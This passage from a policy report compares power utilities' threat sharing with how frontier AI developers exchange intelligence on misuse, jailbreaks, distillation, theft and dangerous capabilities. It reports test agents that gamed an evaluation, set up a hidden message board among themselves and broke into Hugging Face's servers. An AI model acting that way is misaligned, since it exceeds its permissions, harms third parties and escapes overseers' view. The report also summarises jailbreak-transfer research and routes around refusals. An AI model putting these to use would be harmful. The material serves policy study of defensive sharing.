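Smaller utilities' computer networks are also often linked to the control systems of much larger ones, according to Protect Our Power, so an attacker might enter through the small company to reach the big one. The larger company therefore has a direct interest in warning the smaller one, even if it never gets information in return.

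If utilities share because they don't compete for customers, companies that do compete would probably share less. But if utilities share because a neighbour's failure can black out their own customers, even fierce rivals might share, provided that harm could spread between them in a similar way.

The fairest test of whether competition affects sharing would compare merchant generators with municipal utilities on the same grid. Both are exposed to their neighbours' failures, but only the generators face much competition. If the generators reported about as often as the utilities, competition would look unimportant. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the E-ISAC does not appear to publish the number of reports by type of company. Nearly all its other members both share a grid and have captive customers, so comparing them would not show which of the two explains their sharing.

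Fewer than 3% of the physical incidents that members shared in 2024 had any impact, and those mostly involved vandalism, theft, gunfire and tampering, according to NRECA. Stealing copper from a substation in one state does not threaten to black out the next. Utilities probably report such thefts because they want to know whether the same gang is working nearby, or how their losses compare with other companies'. Physical connection better explains why utilities share news of attacks on control systems, but some of that reporting is compulsory.

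The risk of a regional failure may also help explain why the reports came from so few companies. A utility with thousands of miles of transmission lines has more to lose from such a failure than a small town's utility does. But it also has a bigger security team, more sites for people to attack and perhaps a lawyer who knows the E-ISAC well, so the concentration of reports is weak evidence for any one of these causes.

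### Has sharing prevented attacks?

No cyberattack has yet cut off electricity to customers in North America, according to Ball. The E-ISAC may deserve some of the credit, but so may the compulsory security standards and the utilities' own staff. Ball also described the Chinese state groups Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon as seeking lasting access to networks, which they could use for disruption in future. If a group is waiting, the lack of outages is poor evidence that anyone has stopped it.

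The best public example of a useful warning also concerns Volt Typhoon. CRISP, the programme that monitors traffic at the edge of utilities' networks, began reporting on the group to its participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022. Microsoft and CISA did not describe the group publicly until May 2023. This gave participants about seven months' notice, and Ball said they served more than 90% of US customers.

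That is a substantial head start, but it is much better evidence for automatic monitoring than for voluntary reports. And a warning prevents harm only if recipients search their networks and remove what they find, and outsiders can rarely observe whether they do.

In support of voluntary sharing, the E-ISAC's guide quotes a security specialist at a company in the bulk programme, who credits the centre's analysis with helping to redesign security at several critical sites and with "a significant reduction in incidents". The claim is plausible, since data on when and where thieves strike should help a company place its guards and cameras. But the E-ISAC chose the quotation itself, and gives no numbers or comparison with similar sites that did not take part.

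Outside reviewers have mostly judged how well the industry organises itself. Utility Dive reported that the Solarium Commission's successor called energy one of the strongest sectors for cooperation between companies and government, and praised its leadership and resources. The reviewers did not estimate how many attacks this cooperation had stopped.

Reported incidents have fallen since 2022, but that does not necessarily mean the grid has become much safer. Utilities sent the E-ISAC two compulsory cyber reports under CIP-008-6 in 2021, eight in 2022 and three in each of the next two years, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). In 2025 they sent one, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025* (2026).

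The reports make this doubtful. All sixteen from the first four years described failed attempts. In one of the 2024 cases, a utility received 20 alerts about failed logins from addresses in Wyoming and Florida that used the same username. In another, someone locked about 20 employees out of their accounts by repeatedly guessing passwords. Large companies see failed logins all the time, so the number of reports depends heavily on each utility's own criteria for what counts as an attempt. Since 2023, a NERC team has been working on a minimum expectation for what utilities should report.

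Agencies have also produced very different counts of cyber incidents in the same industry. Sobczak found that in early 2018 the Department of Homeland Security was counting dozens a year in the energy sector. The Department of Energy had recorded eight on the grid since 2015, and officials at FERC had seen none in two years. Lawrence warned at the time that mandatory reporting might make utilities less willing to look for problems. If he was right, a stricter rule could lower the count while leaving more intruders undetected.

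Better sharing can raise or lower the number of reported incidents. If utilities come to trust the E-ISAC, they will report things they used to keep quiet about, and the number will rise. But if forty of them act on an alert and the attackers give up, there will be forty fewer incidents to report. The E-ISAC could learn more by asking members whether they searched for an indicator after an alert, whether they found it, and how far the intruder had got by then.

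## What threat intelligence would AI developers have to share?

A warning from a power company might contain little more than an internet address and a few lines on what the attackers did. AI developers suffer ordinary break-ins too, and could report them in much the same way. But many of the threats they face involve the models themselves, and a sharing body would have to handle six kinds of information about them:

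- people misusing models, for example to write malware or run scams
- jailbreaks
- distillation campaigns, in which someone secretly trains a model on a stronger model's outputs against its developer's terms
- attempts to steal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which in effect are the model) or to infiltrate the developer's staff
- harmful actions by a developer's own AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks
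- newly found dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into well-defended networks

The Frontier Model Forum sorts similar information into three broader categories: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. But reports of jailbreaks and reports of stolen passwords, for instance, differ a good deal in how long they stay useful and how much they reveal.

| Kind | What a report contains | Would it help another developer? | Roughly how fast it goes stale | What a rival could learn about the sender |
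|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Accounts, addresses, methods, often parts of conversations | Often, because the same people use several companies' models | Accounts in days, methods in months | Who some customers were, and how long the misuse went unnoticed |
| Jailbreaks | A working attack, and how reliably it works on which models | Sometimes, depending mainly on the other developer's safeguards | Exact wording once developers patch it, the underlying technique more slowly | Which safeguards failed, and on what subjects |
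| Distillation | Account networks, traffic patterns, the abilities that the copier wanted | Yes, if its models are worth copying | Accounts in hours or days, patterns in weeks or months | Its most valued abilities, its detection methods and its losses |
| Theft and infiltration | Malware, addresses, false identities, the route the intruder tried | Yes, much like an ordinary cyber warning | Addresses in hours or days, methods in months | Weak points, suppliers and secret projects |
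| Own agents | A timeline, the tools the agents used, records of their reasoning | Yes, if it trains or tests agents in similar ways | Software flaws once patched, behaviour perhaps not for several models | Unreleased models, testing methods and missed alarms |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test results and the conditions that produced them | Yes, especially if it will soon reach the same level | Months, until other models catch up | How far its research has got |

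### Misuse

People who misuse one company's model often use another's as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company noticed this more and more in 2025. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also confirmed it had already disrupted an actor that Anthropic had recently flagged.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a detailed example. In May, an automatic filter stopped its model Claude from helping with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help vaccine research, but this project was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave covert access to US models to dozens of life scientists in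 countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developers had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

The competitor presumably could not have known that another company's model would have refused the same request. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected developers and with governments, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and counted any test question that reached Claude as a failure. By then a list of the banned accounts would have been nearly useless, but the competitor could still have learned what to look for from a description of the rerouting.

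Sometimes no single developer sees enough to recognise the misuse. Anthropic also described a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio used Claude for the personas' conversations, a second model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and a third to produce profile pictures. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and a company that saw only the pictures would have had even less evidence of misuse. Anthropic told the other model providers what it had found. It published the studio's web addresses and an outline of how the apps had evaded app-store reviews, but sent more specific indicators, such as the identities of the apps' publishers, to Apple and Google. The E-ISAC similarly sends different versions of a warning to different recipients.

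Indicators may become outdated even faster as attackers automate. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products couldn't detect it.

A misuse report reveals information about the sender's customers, but mostly those it has just banned. A company might worry more about admitting how long their misuse went unnoticed.

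### Jailbreaks

A utility that reports a suspicious internet address reveals little about itself. The address belongs to the attacker, many other companies might have seen it, and nobody can break into a substation just by knowing it. A jailbreak report is riskier to send because it has to include a working attack, which anyone who obtains the report can use until every affected developer has a fix. The report also shows which of the sender's safeguards failed and on what subjects.

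Removing the sender's name may not hide its identity for long. Suppose one of six developers in a sharing body receives an unattributed jailbreak. Its staff can quickly try the jailbreak on the other five companies' models, and if it works on only one, that model's developer is probably the source. The sender could fix its own model first, but if the jailbreak still works on the other four, the one it fails on is probably the sender's. The sender is harder to identify if the jailbreak works on several models and fails on several others.

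A publicly known jailbreak can seriously harm the model's developer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recounts how an alleged jailbreak found by Amazon researchers led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after the model's launch. Anthropic responded that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. Whether or not the jailbreak was severe, the episode may make developers hesitate to write down their own failures.

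Outside researchers who find jailbreaks have to sign secrecy agreements to take part in the main reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. A newer Anthropic programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings but doesn't cover other subjects, such as biological weapons.

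### Do jailbreaks carry over to other companies' models?

Sharing jailbreaks is worth the risk only if they often work on more than one company's models. Recent tests have produced very different results, partly because they measured different things.

In *JailBound* (2026), researchers developed attacks on a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, then tried them on other models without adjusting them to each target. Across two sets of requests, the attacks succeeded on average 20.8% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded more often on small open models from Meta (41.2%) and Google (43.9%). None of the three commercial models was its developer's latest when the results came out in November 2026, so the attacks may succeed less often on newer ones.

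A test of AI agents that handle payments found much less carry-over. For *APort Vault* (2026), researchers replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models to see whether any would produce a payment that the agent had no permission to make. Only ten single-message attacks worked, each on just one model. Of the attacks spread over several messages, 73 beat at least one model and 40 of those beat a second, but none beat more than five. (These figures leave out tests in which the agent had instructions to comply.)

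The multi-message results imply that an attack which had beaten one model had roughly a one in ten chance of beating any given other model. Fewer than 3% of the attacks beat any model at all, so a security team with a day to test its own agent would do much better to start with attacks that had already worked on a rival's.

The recipient's safeguards also matter a great deal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models with 1,500 jailbreaks in July 2026. The researchers assembled 1,000 of these at random from mostly public techniques, and experts guided the design of the other 500. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

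Of the 500 expert-guided jailbreaks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 were universal on both. None of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The makers of Grok and Gemini could have learned a lot from each other's reports, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have gained little from them.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak also worked on a second model depended partly on how strong it was against the first and how similarly the two models represented text internally. This suggests that the most valuable reports would describe attacks that beat well-defended models, and that developers with weaker defences would gain most from them. Developers with stronger defences would be best placed to send such reports but might get much less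 in return.

The exact wording of a jailbreak loses value quickly once it circulates, because developers patch it. Timm and colleagues therefore mostly adapted public techniques instead of copying prompts, and found that the underlying mechanism could still work in a new form. A report that contained only the wording would help a developer block that one attack but not close variants of it.

### Distillation campaigns

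Distillation reports are more like the grid's indicators, since they consist largely of accounts, addresses and traffic patterns. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

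Any one of these requests might look harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible.

Lists of accounts become outdated almost immediately. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resale services supplied several companies. A warning about such a service would therefore stay useful for longer than a list of its accounts. The copiers also switch quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

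On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of systematically extracting abilities from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies listed which models each company had targeted, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. They also described how the companies disguised their traffic and automatically switched routes when a developer blocked one, and recommended that the industry share intelligence. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

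Anthropic's September report covered seven companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which were not among the six in the advisory. The advisory included StepFun, which the report did not. The agencies may have chosen their six for other reasons, but the difference is consistent with no single developer seeing every campaign.

Two days later, WaterISAC passed the advisory on to water utilities in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), under the Traffic Light Protocol's clear label. Water utilities can do little about distillation, and the AI developers who can act on it would want details too sensitive for a label that allows public release.

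Anthropic observed staff at Zhipu give up trying to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable 5 and switch to an older Claude model and another US developer's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic's public report doesn't name the other developer. A private warning would have to reach that developer to be useful, and Anthropic would then be telling a competitor that its safeguards looked weaker.

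A developer that shares a detailed report would also reveal which of its models' abilities outsiders most want to copy, how it detects copying, and how much they took before it stopped them. A rival could use the information about targeted abilities to decide what to work on next.

Distillation can make jailbreaks more dangerous too. Angell and colleagues trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions and found that jailbreaks developed on the copy then worked better on the original. An attacker could therefore develop jailbreaks on a copy, where the original's developer can't see the attempts.

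### Theft and infiltration

Reports about attempted theft would often resemble the power company's warning about an email attachment. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over access keys for several providers' models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not reach it.

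A quick warning from the first company could have helped many of the others, but it would have arrived too late if lawyers had spent a week reviewing it. The criminal wanted access to a model rather than its weights. Stolen weights would be a greater loss, because the developer couldn't monitor the thief's use of the model or switch it off.

Staff can also take secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Other people try to get hired under false pretences. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes banned accounts whose users appeared to be preparing material for deceptive IT job applications with OpenAI's models. Recruiters at any AI company could use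 a description of the false identities.

A developer can usually warn others about a false identity or a piece of malware without revealing much about its own work. It reveals much more if it explains which secret project an intruder was after or which supplier let the intruder in.

### A developer's own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages.

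METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

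OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

There had been earlier signs. Agents had been leaving notes in Artifactory since May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A warning to other developers at that point might have led them to check what their own agents were doing with shared tools. They had reason to check, since METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But the people in charge of incident response at OpenAI did not yet grasp the significance of the message board, so even with a sharing agreement they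 would not have known to warn anyone.

OpenAI did promptly report one part of the problem. On 6 July it told JFrog, the company behind Artifactory, about a software flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Such reports are routine in cybersecurity and lose much of their value once users install a fix. The agents' habit of looking for ways to cheat and communicate could last longer, because a new model trained in a similar way might look for them in different software.

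A full account of the incident had to reveal more than a report about a flaw in someone else's product would. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased research model had driven most of the attack. It also disclosed how it tested such models and which alarms it had missed. But the company withheld some details from METR's public report as intellectual property, including the exact length of the transcripts and part of the name one agent had chosen for itself. It also limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

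METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the additional redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This suggests that a developer can explain such an incident without giving away everything of commercial value. But METR also acknowledged that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this risk had affected some of its decisions about what to publish. The work took three people a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, much more effort than sending an indicator.

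### Dangerous capabilities

A developer that discovers a dangerous new ability in its model could warn other developers before their models acquire it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations so that they could find and patch weaknesses. Rivals also learned from the announcement that such skills were achievable. An earlier private warning would have given them more time to prepare safeguards, but also to develop models with the same skills.

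Some discoveries reveal less about the developer that shares them. Anthropic found in its research that distillation from a frontier model can help produce dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Other developers can use this finding when they decide which traffic to block, and they learn hardly anything about Anthropic's next model. A test result with the model's score, the computing power it used and its planned release date would reveal more. Other developers might need only the score and enough detail to repeat the test.

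### Customers' conversations

Evidence of misuse often consists of what users typed. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users in an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions. Another developer could learn a great deal from those reports, but records of what users typed can also contain private information about people who did nothing wrong.

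In the dating-app case, some of the targeted users told the AI personas about serious illness. Anthropic's distillation evidence included names, email addresses and company data from users of Chinese models, because DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed their users' conversations into Claude. Many of those people probably didn't know that Anthropic held their data. If Anthropic sent the full records to OpenAI and Google, two more companies would hold that personal data.

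Even an account name can point to the wrong person. Anthropic described a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. If several developers banned every account on a shared list without checking, a company whose keys had been stolen could lose access to all of those developers' models at once.

Business customers also have commercial reasons for privacy. A bank's conversations with Claude might show which products the bank is developing and how much it relies on Anthropic, and a rival AI developer would be interested in both.

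Developers can reduce these risks by describing methods and traffic patterns without sending the conversations. They can also run email addresses through a one-way function, which turns each address into a code that is hard to reverse. A recipient that applies the same function to its own customer list can look for matches without seeing the original addresses. Matching addresses helps less against networks that open thousands of accounts with disposable addresses. Developers would also have to determine whether the law allows such an exchange.

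A developer may have no conversations to examine, because some customers use services that promise not to retain their data. The users of the platform in the chikungunya case reached Claude through one of these services. Anthropic learned about the operation partly because the platform's developers had built it using other accounts outside that arrangement.

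## What do frontier developers already tell each other?

Frontier developers already warn one another through a private channel run by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have used the channel to exchange jailbreaks, and at least three of them have used it to counter distillation. Outsiders know little about how much the members share or how well the channel works.

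### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. To join, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A developer almost a year behind the leaders could therefore still qualify.

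The members fund the Forum through fees and control it through a board, to which each appoints one director. Most of the directors work in policy and public affairs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). They include Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

The Forum is small. It hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its first other employee the following March, and it does not appear to publish how many people work there now. In its first financial year, to June 2024, it collected $2 million in fees and spent about $1 million, a fifth of it on lawyers, according to its tax filing on Siviq, a website that publishes such records. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. That money also had to cover work on biological risks, cybersecurity and guidance for managing dangerous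 models. The E-ISAC had a budget of $21.9 million in 2018, but it serves far more organisations, so the Forum is not necessarily short of money. Still, the Forum cannot employ many analysts and probably relies on its members' staff for most of the analysis.

### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum began by sharing material its members had already published. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them. It did the same with OpenAI's threat reports. Sharing this material carried little risk for the company that wrote it, since anyone could already read it.

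Sharing unpublished information took longer to arrange. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members then signed an agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

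- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or tampering with its training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including indicators and information about who is responsible
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

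The agreement allows members to share this information but does not require them to. A developer that finds a jailbreak affecting all six companies can fix its own model without telling anyone.

The agreement is also deliberately narrow. It covers serious risks to national security and public safety that are specific to frontier AI, so much ordinary misuse probably falls outside it. One example is the dating-app operation that Anthropic uncovered, which deceived thousands of people but involved neither weapons nor hacking. Anthropic told the other model providers about it anyway, so developers do share some information outside the Forum's categories.

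A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, including improving attack detection, testing models for dangerous abilities and training a model to close a known safety gap.

These limits work better for some information than for others. Suppose Google warns OpenAI that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of industrial control system, and sends the test that revealed this. OpenAI may run the test on its own models to see whether they are dangerous too, but it may not use the test to build a better hacking product. But OpenAI's managers now also know how far Google's research has got, and they can hardly forget this when they next decide what to work on. The Forum does not appear to have published how it would detect or respond to violations.

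### What the members have shared

The fullest public account of the first year is the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026. The Forum reported that its members had shared information in the categories the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop datasets and guidance for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

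A repository is presumably a collection of jailbreaks that each developer can run against its own models. That could be very useful, because in the payment-agent tests, attacks that beat one model did much better than average against others. But a company might assemble a repository over several months, so this example gives little evidence of whether members warn each other on the day they find something.

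The Forum has not published the number of reports, which members sent them or how quickly they arrived. In May 2026 it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not name any. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had described the agreement's implementation and use as unclear in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

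There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. An account of how a developer fixed a jailbreak might help someone get around the fix, and a count of reports for each company would embarrass the one that ranked last. Neither reason applies to the total number of reports or to the typical delay between finding a flaw and sharing it.

In February the Forum also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and described sharing only among its six members.

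### Sharing is different from reporting and responding

The Forum wants to keep its information-sharing channel separate from incident reporting and incident response. OpenAI's trouble with its agents in July 2026 illustrates the differences. When OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it had to contain them and tell the victim, which is incident response. Any formal notice to a government authority would have been incident reporting. A warning to Anthropic and Google in June that agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared software store would have been information sharing.

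In its May brief, the Forum argued that early signs like those notes belong in a voluntary channel. A law requiring developers to report every anomaly would overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports, and might discourage companies from telling one another about things they did not yet understand. But a voluntary channel helps only if somebody recognises that an early sign matters, and OpenAI's staff did not.

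The Forum told a NIST workshop in the same month that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Unlike a utility writing to the E-ISAC, an AI developer that sends the Forum a warning should therefore not have to work out which parts were voluntary and which were required.

### Cooperating against distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that violated their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and described the collaboration as rare.

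The members had already exchanged jailbreaks before they shared information about distillation. But the distillation sharing is the clearest public example of named rivals cooperating against a particular group of outsiders. They found it easier than other kinds of sharing, likely for two reasons.

One reason is that the developers had a common competitor. Suppose a Chinese company wants to use distillation to copy the coding skills of an American model, and Anthropic blocks it. If the company then copies OpenAI's model instead, it still has a product that competes with Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore benefits directly when OpenAI's defences improve. It benefits much less when OpenAI fixes a jailbreak, and might even win some customers if OpenAI doesn't. Distillation thus connects AI developers somewhat as shared wires connect utilities, because a failure at one company can harm the others.

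The other reason is that reporting distillation is not very embarrassing. A developer that reports a jailbreak admits that its safeguards failed, whereas one that reports distillation is the victim and implies that its model is worth copying. A private warning reveals more than the companies' public statements did, but all three had already acknowledged distillation publicly in February 2026, OpenAI in a letter to a congressional committee and Google and Anthropic in published reports.

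This one case does not show which reason mattered more. A harder test would be whether developers promptly warn one another when their own agents misbehave, which is embarrassing and usually involves no common competitor.

The cooperation also had limits. Two months after Bloomberg's report, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. This suggests that companies' lawyers were still stopping them from sharing some information.

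The cooperation also did not stop the copying. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran from May to July and was far larger than those Anthropic had reported in February. It might have been larger still without rivals' warnings, and better detection may explain part of the increase. But the companies have published nothing that lets outsiders judge how much their cooperation helped.

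### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a scheme for incidents involving AI agents. The Nvidia-backed alliance promotes openly available models and security tools, and had more than 120 member organisations at the time. Staff from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped draft the proposal, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three weeks earlier.

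The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Its designers modeled it on NASA's aviation reporting system, which Patrick Miller had once suggested as a model for the E-ISAC. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that surrounds an agent to a flight recorder, because it can record everything the agent does.

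Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system broke into somebody else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after the AI's operator suspected that it had no permission. They would have to report the incident even if the agent mistakenly believed it was in a simulation. Members would also preserve evidence such as the agent's instructions, the tools it used and the passwords it had.

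OpenAI's July incident illustrates the timetable. If the deadlines had run from 19 July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, it would have had to tell Hugging Face as soon as possible (it did so the next day) and send the exchange a confidential report by about 23 July. It would normally have published the basic facts by 18 August and an update on its repairs by 17 October. Cybersecurity Dive reported a further 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

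Certain near misses would count too. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes security researcher Jacob Krell, who expects these to be the most valuable reports. A break-in makes the news, but an agent's failed attempt to get past a boundary normally stays secret, even though another company's agent may try the same thing and succeed. Krell also points out that there is often no patch to issue when an agent misbehaves, so the usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't fit.

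The proposal asks for more than the Forum does, because members would have duties and deadlines. It offers little protection in return. Axios noted that it has no formal safe harbour, a promise that companies would not suffer legally for what they disclosed. A developer would write a detailed account of its own failure, preserve the evidence and, in many cases, publish some of the details within a month. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped write the proposal, and the developers with some of the most serious incidents to report were not in the alliance. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the exchange as a request for comments, so it was not yet known whether anyone would report to it.

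### Who is outside

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join the alliance at its launch, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. They and Meta are missing from the list of partners in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Amazon and Microsoft are the only companies on the list that also belong to the Forum. SpaceXAI, Mistral and Cohere belong to the alliance but not the Forum.

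SpaceXAI in particular could gain a lot from the Forum's jailbreak repositories because its model, Grok, did badly in the July 2026 jailbreak tests.

The large Chinese developers belong to neither group, and the Forum's members are unlikely to invite companies they accuse of copying their models. If all six members ban someone who then moves to a Chinese model, they cannot warn that model's developer through the Forum.

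In September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch another body by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were undecided or at least not public. If it could penalise developers, they would want a firm assurance that it would never see their warnings to the Forum, just as utilities want an assurance that NERC's enforcement staff will never see what they share with the E-ISAC.

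### The Forum and the E-ISAC

The Forum already does for AI developers some of what the E-ISAC does for utilities, but under very different arrangements.

| | Frontier Model Forum | E-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Six companies that the Forum has admitted | More than 1,900 member and partner organisations |
| Payment | Fees, which a company can stop paying by leaving | Mostly a compulsory charge on companies that supply electricity |
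| Control | A board of members' representatives | NERC's independent trustees, with advice from utility executives |
| Government access | No regular channel announced | Unattributed reports, plus a joint monitoring programme with the Department of Energy |
| Removal of names | No published rules | A code that limits who may see a company's name |
| Public reporting | Examples of what members shared | Some figures on members, incidents and participation |

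Companies' continued membership in the Forum is only weak evidence that the sharing is useful. They could leave if membership weren't worth the fees, but membership also gives them a say in the Forum's guidance on AI safety, and a few million dollars a year is a trivial sum for companies of this size.

The Forum cannot fine its members, so developers don't face the risk that utilities' lawyers raise most often about the E-ISAC. A developer's lawyers may still worry that a regulator or court will obtain the information the developer shared.

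Removing names would do little to hide who sent a report in a group of six. But a small group also makes it easier to notice who never contributes. Many hundreds of utilities only read the E-ISAC's alerts, so one more doesn't stand out. If Meta sent nothing for a year, the other five members would probably know, provided the Forum let them see where reports came from.

In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with government partners. Many developers have their own voluntary arrangements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Meserole. Officials may therefore hear about a threat from one company without learning what the other five have seen. The E-ISAC, by contrast, can combine reports from several utilities before passing them to the government.

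Meserole also urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because it is quicker to build on existing trust. The argument is reasonable, but Meserole heads one of those channels, and Congress has little evidence to check it against. Nobody outside the Forum can tell how much its six members share, or how often. The E-ISAC's 2019 figures made its members look reluctant to share, but they at least showed reformers where the problem was.

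## Does competition give companies a reason to hold back?

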